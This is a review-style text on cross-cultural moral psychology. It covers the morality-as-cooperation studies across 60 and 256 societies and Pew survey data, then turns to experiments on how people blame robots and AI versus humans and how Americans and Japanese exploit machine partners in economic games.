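Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, describe seven kinds of act that solve such problems.

1. Helping kin. A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread if r × b > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost.
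2. Helping one's group. People who hunt or defend a village together all gain, but only if they coordinate.
3. Reciprocity. Someone who accepts help and never returns it comes out ahead, unless others help only those who return favors.
4. Bravery. Rivals can show how strong they are instead of fighting to the end.
5. Deference. The weaker rival can then give way, which spares both of them the fight.
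6. Fair division. Rivals can split what they both want.
7. Respect for prior possession, as with the two herders.

Curry and colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation includes kin, reciprocity, bravery and property, none of which has its own foundation in moral foundations theory. It doesn't treat care and purity, which are moral foundations, as separate categories. Curry and colleagues consider care too general, because helping a child and helping a trading partner solve different problems, and they see no direct link between purity and cooperation.

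The theory predicts that every society will consider all seven kinds of act good. The one exception is that people may condemn such an act when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when bank robbers are loyal to each other.

### What ethnographers recorded in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the prediction with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies from hundreds of societies. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, chosen to limit how many share a common history. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009.

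Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of act as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For fair division it was only 0.14, mainly because the third reader counted praise for any sharing, while the other two counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three readers then resolved all their differences by discussion.

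In 961 of 962 observations, people considered the cooperative act good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by anyone. Seven other passages about Chuuk supported respect for property.

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of act than for others. For fair division, there are 17 passages about nine societies. Even if these nine were a random sample, up to 28 percent of all societies could be exceptions, since a sample of nine would then still have about a 5 percent chance of including none (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). For property, with 54 societies, the same calculation gives a limit of about 5 percent. Gaps in the record do not show that a society lacked a value, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the record.

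The coding rules also made agreement easier to find. Mentioning "family loyalty" was enough to count as approval. Seeking revenge and forgiving someone who apologizes both counted as reciprocity, so a society that praised revenge and one that praised forgiveness would appear to agree. Respecting property meant not stealing from one's own group "at least", so a society could allow raids on outsiders and still meet the definition. Dividing something equally and dividing it by contribution could both count as fair, so the equal-shares rule and the contribution rule for the city's apartments would count as the same value.

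### Reading 256 societies by machine

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, added 196 societies from the same archive. They compiled a list of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "reciprocated" for reciprocity, and had a computer calculate what percentage of each paragraph's words came from each list. A statistical model fitted to the paragraphs that people had already coded turned these percentages into a yes or no for each value.

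| Kind of act | Passages calling it good (60 societies) | Societies where people found it (60) | Societies where the model found it (same 60) | Societies where the model found it (196 others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the model also counted generosity) | 101 | 53% | 92% | 78% |
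| Deference | 133 | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 17 | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect for prior possession | 218 | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The model detects moral values far too often. It flagged 579 of the hand-coded paragraphs for helping kin, but human readers had found that value in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argue that moral words are about equally frequent in the new societies, so the errors should be about the same and the true figures should be similar too. This is plausible, but they did not hand-code any of the new paragraphs to check.

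A word count also cannot distinguish praise from blame. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a paragraph saying that helping your family is good would get the same score as one saying it is bad. The larger study therefore shows that ethnographers in all regions mention these subjects when they write about ethics. The evidence that people approve of the acts still comes from the original 60 societies.

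When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, and another that they feel no obligation to return help. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show one cooperative value competing with another. That explanation fits the cattle raids, which display courage, but the researchers don't say which value would compete with bravery among the !Kung.

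### Which duty comes first, and to whom

Both studies test only whether a society ever counts a kind of act as good, not how strongly people hold a value, which value prevails in a conflict, or who is entitled to help. Curry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their impression from the ethnographies was that some societies put family before the group while others put the group first, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group harmony in others.

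The philosopher David Wong, in a commentary published with the 60-society study, gives an example of such a conflict within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both could agree that helping kin and respecting property are good, yet they would give the son opposite advice.

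Ethnographies also record little about disagreement within a society. A popular article from TVOL (2018) nevertheless concludes from the 60-society study that everyone agrees cooperating is right. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns more generally that databases of coded ethnographies have missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

Curry and other colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure how strongly individuals hold each of the theory's values. Curry reports that people's answers varied along seven separate dimensions, as the theory predicts. This is evidence about the structure of moral concerns, but it does not show how strong they are in each country. The theory predicts that their strength will vary, because people should care most about the kinds of cooperation they depend on. To test this, Alfano and colleagues call for giving the questionnaire to representative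 samples in different cultures.

### Is all of morality about cooperation?

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected in another commentary that people also moralize conduct that has little to do with cooperation, such as the treatment of corpses and many sexual acts. He asked what evidence could show the theory was false. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the examples of the Indian taboo on killing cows and the ban on selling one's own kidneys, which prevents deals that would benefit both sides.

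Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may solve problems of cooperation. Careless disposal of corpses can spread disease, and infidelity breaks an agreement between partners. Indians may protect cows because they see them as family, symbols of their group, signs of wealth or animals that deserve gratitude. Any of these could be true, but a theory that can offer four explanations for one taboo is hard to refute. It would be more convincing if it predicted which societies will have which taboos.

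Bloom also argued that hitting someone is a basic moral wrong everywhere. Curry and colleagues answered that people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative, and approve of it in punishment and self-defense. This fits Barrett and colleagues' finding that people in all ten societies studied accepted self-defense as an excuse. But people would have given the same answers if they believed in a basic rule against harm that has a few exceptions.

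Smith and Kurzban's objection about fairness matters more for machines. They describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. The player who worked more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other preferred an even split. Curry and colleagues accept this, since their theory predicts that people will prefer whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. So two people can both value fair division and still disagree about which split is fair.

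### Nine particular acts in 25 countries

In 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked representative samples in 25 countries whether each of nine acts was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table shows the percentage who called each act unacceptable (or "morally wrong", in the American version of the survey).

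| Act | Lowest country | Median | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | France, 53% | 77% | Indonesia and Turkey, 92% |
| Using marijuana | Canada, 19% | 52% | Indonesia, 91% |
| Gambling | Canada, 27% | 49% | Indonesia, 89% |
| Viewing pornography (not asked in India) | Japan, 20% | 49% | Indonesia and Nigeria, 85% |
| Having an abortion | Sweden, 5% | 32% | Indonesia, 93% |
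| Homosexuality | Germany and Sweden, 5% | 28% | Nigeria, 96% |
| Drinking alcohol | Australia and Sweden, 7% | 24% | Indonesia, 83% |
| Getting a divorce | Sweden, 4% | 12% | India, 65% |
| Using contraceptives | Sweden, 1% | 8% | India, 48% |

Extramarital affairs are the only act that a majority condemns in every country. On homosexuality the countries could hardly be further apart. Converting the national percentages to log-odds gives a variance between countries of about 2.57, so the between-country share of variance is

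2.57 / (2.57 + 3.29) ≈ 0.44.

The share is only about 10 percent for affairs. So nationality is a good guide to a person's view of homosexuality, but not of affairs.

Interviewers visited people at home in some countries and telephoned them in others, and people may be more reluctant to express an unpopular view face to face. Every country where more than 60 percent condemned homosexuality had face-to-face interviews. But Argentina also had them, and only 19 percent condemned homosexuality there. A difference in interviewing is also very unlikely to explain a gap of 91 percentage points.

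Religion alone does not account for the differences. Among Muslims, 93 percent in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with about a third in Israel. Among Christians, the figure is 40 percent in Spain and 7 percent in Sweden. These gaps within religions are a reason for caution about Atari and colleagues' conclusion that moral values differ more between religions than between nations.

Some of these judgments also change quickly. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who called divorce unacceptable fell from 59 to 30 percent, while in India it rose from 53 to 65 percent. A developer who based an AI system's values on the 2013 survey would have been wrong about the majority view in Kenya by 2025.

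Morality-as-cooperation can explain the wide condemnation of affairs, because an affair breaks an agreement. It has more difficulty explaining the condemnation of homosexuality, which Bloom had listed among the acts that people moralize without regard to cooperation. Curry and colleagues' reply offers explanations for the other sexual acts on his list, but not for homosexuality. The acts that divide countries most may be those for which people disagree about whether anyone else has a stake in them. Pew's data could help test this, since respondents could answer that an act was not a moral issue.

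### Whether an assistant may favor its user

Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant to get her the earliest appointment with a specialist. A slot opens, and the assistant can book it within a second, before the clinic offers it to a stranger who has been waiting longer. Reciprocity is a reason to take the slot, because the patient pays for the assistant. Fair division is a reason to leave it, and respect for prior possession may be another, if a place in line counts as property. Even if every society approved of all three values, that would not settle whether the assistant should take the slot.

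It is also unclear how these values apply to an assistant. The ethnographers described duties among people who had relatives, neighbors and rivals. An assistant has no family, and people could disagree about whether it owes anything to its user, the company that built it or the other patients. Curry and colleagues counted favoring members of one's own group as a form of helping the group. The 60 societies approved of helping the group wherever the records mentioned it, but nobody asked them whether a machine and its user form a group.

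Researchers would have to put this case to people in several countries, varying how long the stranger has waited and how ill each patient is. Even if people everywhere agreed that a human secretary may take the slot for her employer, they might not let an AI assistant do the same if thousands of patients used it at once, since patients without one might never get an early appointment.

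## How people judge a machine and a person for the same act

Researchers test whether people hold a machine to the same standards as a person by giving participants the same story and changing only who acts. Half of the participants might read that a pharmacist gave a patient the wrong drug, and the other half that a dispensing robot did. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a difference in average answers too large to be chance must come from the change of agent.

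Studies can ask what the agent should do, whether the act was permissible, how wrong it was, how much blame the agent deserves, and how responsible others are, such as a robot's manufacturer. People may judge the machine and the person alike on one question and differently on another. For example, they may find a mistake equally wrong whether a pharmacist or a robot makes it, but blame the robot less and its manufacturer more.

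*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared moral judgments of a robot, an individual human and a company, and varied what the agent knew and whether any harm followed. Participants rated the act almost equally wrong for all three agents. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four conditions, and in the fourth the difference was not significant.

They also blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it didn't. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) concludes from more than 80 experiments that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The robot result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because people judging the robot by outcomes should have blamed it more when harm followed.

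### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

Many of these studies use a mining version of the trolley problem. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall, killing all four. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three studies of a dilemma with the same numbers of deaths. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person, but they blamed a human more for the sacrifice.

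An early experiment also found that people expected robots, more than humans, to make the sacrifice, but that difference has not held up well in later research. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarizes thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, which found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. People still blamed a human less than a robot for doing nothing, perhaps because they sympathize with someone who cannot bring himself to kill but do not extend that sympathy to a robot.

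Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared judgments of robots and humans in Japan and the United States. They found that people in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, cite the study as evidence that judgments of robots converge across cultures.

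People do not always judge a robot more favorably for saving more lives. In the eight experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which had 3,752 participants, doing nothing was not an option, and people judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. Moral Machine visitors had also cared whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

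People do not consistently blame machines more or less than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across different driving situations. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham told 628 people about humans and machines working side by side in driving, medicine and the military. But these participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and blamed it equally whether it was a human or a machine. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

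### Mentioning the engineers

People design how a robot behaves, but few stories mention the designers. Chen and Xie gave the mine train dilemma to 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in sex, age and ethnicity. One group judged a repairman, and another judged an advanced repair robot. A third group judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last group read the same text as the third but judged whether the engineers may and should program the robot to divert the train.

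| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie conclude that people judge humans and robots alike but become stricter once they see the human design behind the machine. The second claim has stronger support. The share of people who said the robot should divert the train fell by 10.4 percentage points when the scenario mentioned its programmers (p = 0.008), and the share was 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot (p = 0.001). The robot and the repairman did not differ significantly, but with about 250 people per group, the true share for the robot could be anywhere from 2 points below the repairman's to 13 points above it.

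The comparison between the repairman and the engineers matters most for designers, and its statistical significance is borderline. The gap was 8.2 points for permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 points for what the agent should do (p = 0.058). The 95 percent confidence interval for the second gap runs from about zero to 16 points.

Even so, the study shows why "act as a human should" is an unclear target for an AI system. The phrase could mean what a person at the switch should do or what a person programming it in advance should do. A third possible target is the norms that people apply only to machines. The repairman has seconds to decide about one train, while the engineers have months and their decision will apply to every future train. People might accept a tragic choice in an emergency but object to making it a policy. They might also object to letting a machine decide at all. Of those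 who judged the programmed robot, 12.4 percent mainly argued in their written explanations that robots lack moral agency, compared with 5.6 percent of those who judged the engineers. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations and call this analysis tentative.

Most people in every group favored diverting the mine train, so a developer's choice of target does not change the majority verdict in that case. The choice could matter in a case like Footbridge, where Moral Machine visitors were on average almost evenly split and a drop of eight points would reverse the majority.

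Eighty-nine participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that these people felt an obligation to save lives that outweighed the ban on killing without removing it. A developer who asked only whether the act was permissible, or only whether the agent should do it, could not identify this group.

All of this evidence comes from one country. The story also did not specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data. Many current AI systems learn their behavior in training, and people may judge engineers less strictly for learned behavior than for rules they wrote.

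### A war crime in three countries

Some philosophers argue that machines can create a responsibility gap, in which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for a harm. They reason that a machine that learns and makes its own decisions is not a moral agent, so it can't be responsible, and its programmers and users may have had too little control over it to deserve blame. John Danaher adds that people will still want to punish somebody, so they may blame an innocent person or the machine itself.

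Kneer and Christen tested how people assign responsibility in such a case. They surveyed 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany online, in the participants' own languages. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half of the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and half that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated, from one to seven, how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot, human or AI, and the general were.

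The bombing seemed about equally wrong whether a human or an AI pilot carried it out. But in all three countries people held the human pilot more responsible than the AI pilot, and they held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. The table gives these differences in standard deviations.

| Difference in moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot above AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
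| General who sent the AI above general who sent the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average responsibility rating for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions in any country, so people seem to have shifted responsibility from the pilot to the general. The shift was incomplete, because they held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot. They still assigned much of the responsibility to the AI, whose average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and indistinguishable from it in Japan.

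Kneer and Christen find this worrying because philosophers broadly agree that blaming such a system makes no sense, and an army or a company could exploit people's willingness to blame it. It is uncertain how far that willingness extends beyond online surveys. In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) found that participants in a laboratory would neither blame nor punish a robot, and that online participants were more likely to punish it.

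Kneer and Christen emphasize how similar the three countries were. On no question did the difference between human and machine vary significantly with country. For the pilot's responsibility, however, the test came fairly close (p = 0.088), and samples of about 100 could easily miss a real difference. The standard error of each country's effect *d* is roughly

√(4/n + d²/2n),

where n is the number of participants. This gives 0.20 for both Germany and the United States. The gap between their effects is 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 1.16. Picking the two most different countries after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, so this doesn't establish that Germans distinguish more sharply between humans and machines. But the three countries clearly share only the direction of the effect, and may differ a good deal in its strength.

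In Japan, people held the general responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an AI, while in the United States and Germany they clearly did so only when he had sent the AI. But the Japanese, German and English words for "morally responsible" may differ in strength, so comparing judgments of the human and AI cases within each country is more reliable than comparing countries.

### Deciding what is right and checking that others do it

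People may also object to a machine making a moral decision at all, whatever it decides. Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) summarizes the finding for parole by saying that people consider it less permissible for an AI than for a human to decide who gets parole, mainly because they think an AI cannot feel.

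This aversion depends partly on the job. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people in the United States about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labor. For half of them, the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to check that it followed them. For the other half, the company had no such rules yet and needed someone to decide what they should be. Participants rated whether a human or an AI doing the job would lead to more ethical outcomes, using a slider from 0 (completely favoring the human) to 100 (completely favoring the AI).

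The average was 46.89 for checking and 34.47 for deciding. People found AI more acceptable for checking, but did not prefer it for either task. With a standard error of about 3, the average for checking can't be distinguished from the midpoint, but people clearly preferred the human for deciding.

Some Americans strongly want an AI to do the checking, and others strongly want a human. The average answer was near the midpoint of the slider, but the standard deviation was 38, compared with 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the slider, so many people must have chosen positions near one end or the other.

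Four earlier experiments by the same researchers, three with US residents and one with Australian students, seem more favorable to AI. In the first, people were more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI rather than one of the company's executives checked that manufacturing was ethical (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). But the story also mentioned financial incentives to cheat, and in the next three experiments participants read that executives' pay depended on profits. People may have trusted the AI more than an executive with a conflict of interest, and they might have trusted an independent human inspector just as much. In the slider study, 35 percent of participants in the checking group and 18 percent in the deciding group gave an AI's lack of ulterior motives as their reason, which fits this reading.

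Schenk asked 793 students at two Swiss universities how acceptable they found an AI that decides on its own whether to convict someone of assault. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision on the same events, which Schenk calls mechanical objectivity, and whether it could empathize with the accused and the victim. On a five-point scale, consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. Empathy raised acceptance nearly twice as much among students who placed a high value on relationships and helping others as among those who placed a low value on them.

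The Swiss study had no human judge for comparison, so it doesn't show whether students would prefer a consistent and empathetic AI to a person. It suggests that in court, an AI's consistency, which is its main advantage for checking compliance, would only partly make up for a lack of empathy. Schenk chose Switzerland because he expected the tension between the two ideals to be especially strong there, but confirming that would require a comparison with a second country.

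### How few countries researchers have compared

Studies in more than one country have found two differences in how people judge humans and machines. Americans and Japanese blame a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. Americans, Japanese and Germans hold an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot for the same war crime, and hold the commander who sent it more responsible. People blame the machine more in the first case and less in the second, so a court in a fourth country could not use either finding to predict how the public would react to, for example, a misdiagnosis by an AI.

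In 2024, Kneer and Christen described their study as one of the first cross-cultural ones in this field, and the only other one they pointed to was the comparison of the United States and Japan. Neither study included anyone from China, India, Africa or Latin America. Teychenié and colleagues surveyed people in China and Mexico, but all of their participants judged a self-driving car, with or without a supervising driver, so the results don't show how the same people would judge a human driver who made the same choice.

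The United States, Japan and Germany are all rich, industrialized democracies, and there is reason to expect different results elsewhere. People may hold the AI pilot less responsible than the human because they doubt that it can intend anything. If so, the difference should be smaller in places where intent matters less to moral judgment, such as Yasawa in Fiji, where Barrett and colleagues found that intent had little or no effect on judgments of theft. Researchers could test this by asking people on Yasawa and in Los Angeles to judge a porter and a robot that each carry off the wrong person's bag.

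## Paid games played with people and with machines

In economic games played for real money, people who treat a partner well go home with less, whereas survey respondents give up nothing by saying they would give way to a driverless car. Most of these games pair people with other people, and the results are the baseline for judging how people treat a machine.

### Bargaining in 15 small-scale societies

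In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers a share of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer, because the second player would rather have a little than nothing.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested this prediction in 15 small-scale societies, with stakes worth a day or two's wages, and it failed in all of them. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamelara in Indonesia, compared with about 44 percent in industrial societies. The Hadza of Tanzania came closest to selfish play when making offers, offering roughly the amount that would earn them the most. But they refused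 24 percent of the offers they received, which a purely selfish player would never do.

Societies differed widely in what they considered a fair offer. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as unfairly low ones, because in their societies a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together, and these two features accounted for 68 percent of the variance in average offers. A player's sex, age and wealth made no significant difference.

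Henrich and colleagues think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled and then acted as they would there. The Orma of Kenya, for example, gave generously to a common pot in a game they named after their village collections for schools and roads. If this is right, people's treatment of a machine should depend on what they take it to resemble, such as a game partner or a vending machine.

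### What a player gains by exploiting a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play several games with either another person or an AI agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the player's points first, then the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
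|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Player defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 100 points for defecting and 70 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 30 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. Defecting therefore earns 30 extra points whatever the partner does, but two defectors get only 30 points each, while two cooperators get 70 each. A point was worth two cents, so exploiting a cooperative partner earned a player an extra 60 cents and cost the partner $1.40.

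When the partner is a machine, nobody loses the $1.40, because nobody receives the machine's points. An American who cooperated with the machine gave up 60 cents without benefiting anyone. Karpus and colleagues use the term algorithm exploitation for people's greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person, but they grant that exploiting something that can't feel may often be rational.

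In their Trust game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. She knows the first player has already cooperated, so she can't defend a selfish choice by saying she expected to be cheated.

The machine cooperated as often as people had in the same game and role, and participants read that its developers wanted it to respond to outcomes much as people do. Among second players, 83 percent had expected the machine to cooperate and 79 percent had expected a person to, so distrust doesn't explain why Americans exploited the machine. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either. In another game, Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but halves her own earnings. Americans cooperated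 with the machine in that game about as often as with people (80 and 86 percent, not a significant difference).

### Cooperation in Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. The Japanese participants joined through an online labor market in the summer of 2021, read translated instructions, and earned two yen per point. The table shows the share of players who cooperated.

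| Game and role | United States, human partner | United States, machine | Japan, human partner | Japan, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

People in the two countries did not differ significantly in how often they cooperated with other people, so a general difference in cooperativeness is unlikely to explain why they treated the machine differently.

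In the Trust game, second players in the United States cooperated 41 percentage points less often with the machine than with a person. In Japan the gap was 10 points and not significant. The test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the Japanese gap from about −6 to 26 points, so Japanese players may well exploit machines to some extent. Karpus and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say in their abstract that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. They also calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in the two games combined.

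The evidence that Japanese players exploit machines less than Americans do comes mainly from about 150 second players per country in the Trust game. In the United States, the odds that a second player cooperated with a machine were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a person. In Japan they were 0.65 times, and the difference between the countries was significant (p = 0.006). The Prisoner's Dilemma adds little evidence. Americans cooperated less with machines than with people by 13 points, which was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028) but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided one (p = 0.055). Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the countries did not differ significantly.

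The two sets of data also come from different times, but that probably doesn't explain the contrast with Japan. Although the pandemic could have changed how people treated each other and machines, Americans still exploited the machine when Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game during the pandemic.

### Guilt after exploiting a partner

After each game, players rated six emotions from 0 to 6. Among players who had exploited a machine, the Japanese reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for the Americans. The Japanese players were also angrier, more disappointed, and less victorious and relieved. They were still happy, with an average happiness of 5.1 compared with the Americans' 5.7.

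Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5) than a machine (0.7), while Japanese players felt similar guilt about both. A Japanese tendency to avoid the ends of a scale doesn't seem to explain the results, because after mutual cooperation Japanese players chose extreme ratings as readily as Americans did.

These guilt ratings come only from players who exploited their partner, and people who expected to feel very guilty probably cooperated instead. The Japanese figures would leave out more of these people, since 44 percent of Japanese second players exploited the machine, compared with 66 percent of Americans. If so, the gap in guilt between all Japanese and all American players would be larger than the reported one.

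It is less clear that guilt keeps Japanese players from exploiting the machine. People who see it as a mere program have a reason both to exploit it and to feel no guilt afterwards, so exploitation and lack of guilt could occur together without one causing the other. Karpus and colleagues accept that they found only a correlation.

### Souls, familiarity and the person behind the machine

Religion is a popular explanation for Japanese attitudes toward robots. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) describes the suggestion that Japanese people accept robots more readily because of animism and the Buddhist belief that all things, living or not, have souls. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* reports a similar explanation based on Shinto, along with Japan's robot industry and its heroic cartoon robots.

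Surveys mostly don't show that any of this has made Japanese people fond of robots. Lim and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that, after interacting with social robots, Westerners generally rated them more positively than people from Eastern countries did. In a comparison of seven countries, Americans had the most favorable attitudes to robots. Australians rated a Japanese android more positively than Japanese people did.

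Karpus and colleagues cite the review as showing that people in both Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. The review's evidence on Korea is more mixed. Korean parents were more willing to accept robot tutors than Japanese or Spanish parents were, though knowing more about robots did not necessarily make Koreans like them more.

The surveys count against the idea that Japanese people are especially fond of robots, but people can dislike robots and still refuse to cheat them. Testing the religious explanation requires asking players whether they think a machine could have something like a soul. Karpus and colleagues asked only how religious players were, and found that religiosity made no systematic difference. Religiosity is a poor measure of animism, since people can absorb animist ideas from their culture without being devout.

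Familiarity with robots is another possible explanation. Lim and colleagues suggest that Japanese people have more realistic expectations of robots because they see more of them. But a realistic player would know that a program in an online game has no use for points, which is a reason to exploit it. In one study of French and Japanese people, those with longer exposure to robots had more positive attitudes toward them in both groups, yet the Japanese overall were no more positive than the French. Inferring the effect of exposure from these national averages would have been an ecological fallacy. Most of this research also concerns robots with bodies, while players in the games never saw their partner.

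The research on attitudes is weak. Lim and colleagues warn of low statistical power and inconsistent methods, and one of the 50 studies they reviewed compared a single Japanese participant with a single Chinese one. The findings also conflict. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* cites a study in which Americans, but not Japanese people, became less comfortable with humanlike robots, while Lim and colleagues' review cites one in which Americans liked very humanlike robots more than Japanese people did.

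Karpus and colleagues offer three explanations, which they call speculation. Japanese people may be more likely to think that a machine can feel, as the study of blame for robots in Japan and the United States found. They may care more about their reputation, even when they are playing with a machine. Or they may be thinking of a person who would benefit from the machine's points.

The repeated Trust game partly tested the last idea in the United States. Half of the players read that the machine earned money for the institution it represented, and they still exploited it. Japanese players might respond differently. If they stopped cooperating once they knew that nobody would receive the machine's points, their concern would be for people, not the machine.

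### Other games and other countries

Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the penalty as a recurring finding, but also reports that rewards and punishments can reduce it and that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

Conversation seems to strongly affect whether people cooperate with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and found that once they could exchange messages, they cooperated with an AI at least as much as with a person. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate unconditionally, which 40 percent of players did, compared with 15 percent of those with a human partner. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had almost always defected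 first.

Expectations also vary between experiments. In five games described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the decisions, because they expected it to be selfish. The Americans who played against Karpus and colleagues' machine expected it to cooperate and took advantage of it anyway. If a few messages can remove the machine penalty, and its cause differs between experiments, the contrast between Japan and the United States may not hold in other games.

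Karpus and colleagues say that most games with machines have taken place in Western countries, and they cite a British study that also found algorithm exploitation. They also cite a report that people in China consider it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers. Although that report covers opinions rather than choices with money at stake, it is a reason not to take Japan as representative of East Asia. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which used two economic games to study what people expect of an AI acting on their behalf, calls it crucial to repeat such work in non-Western and less developed countries.

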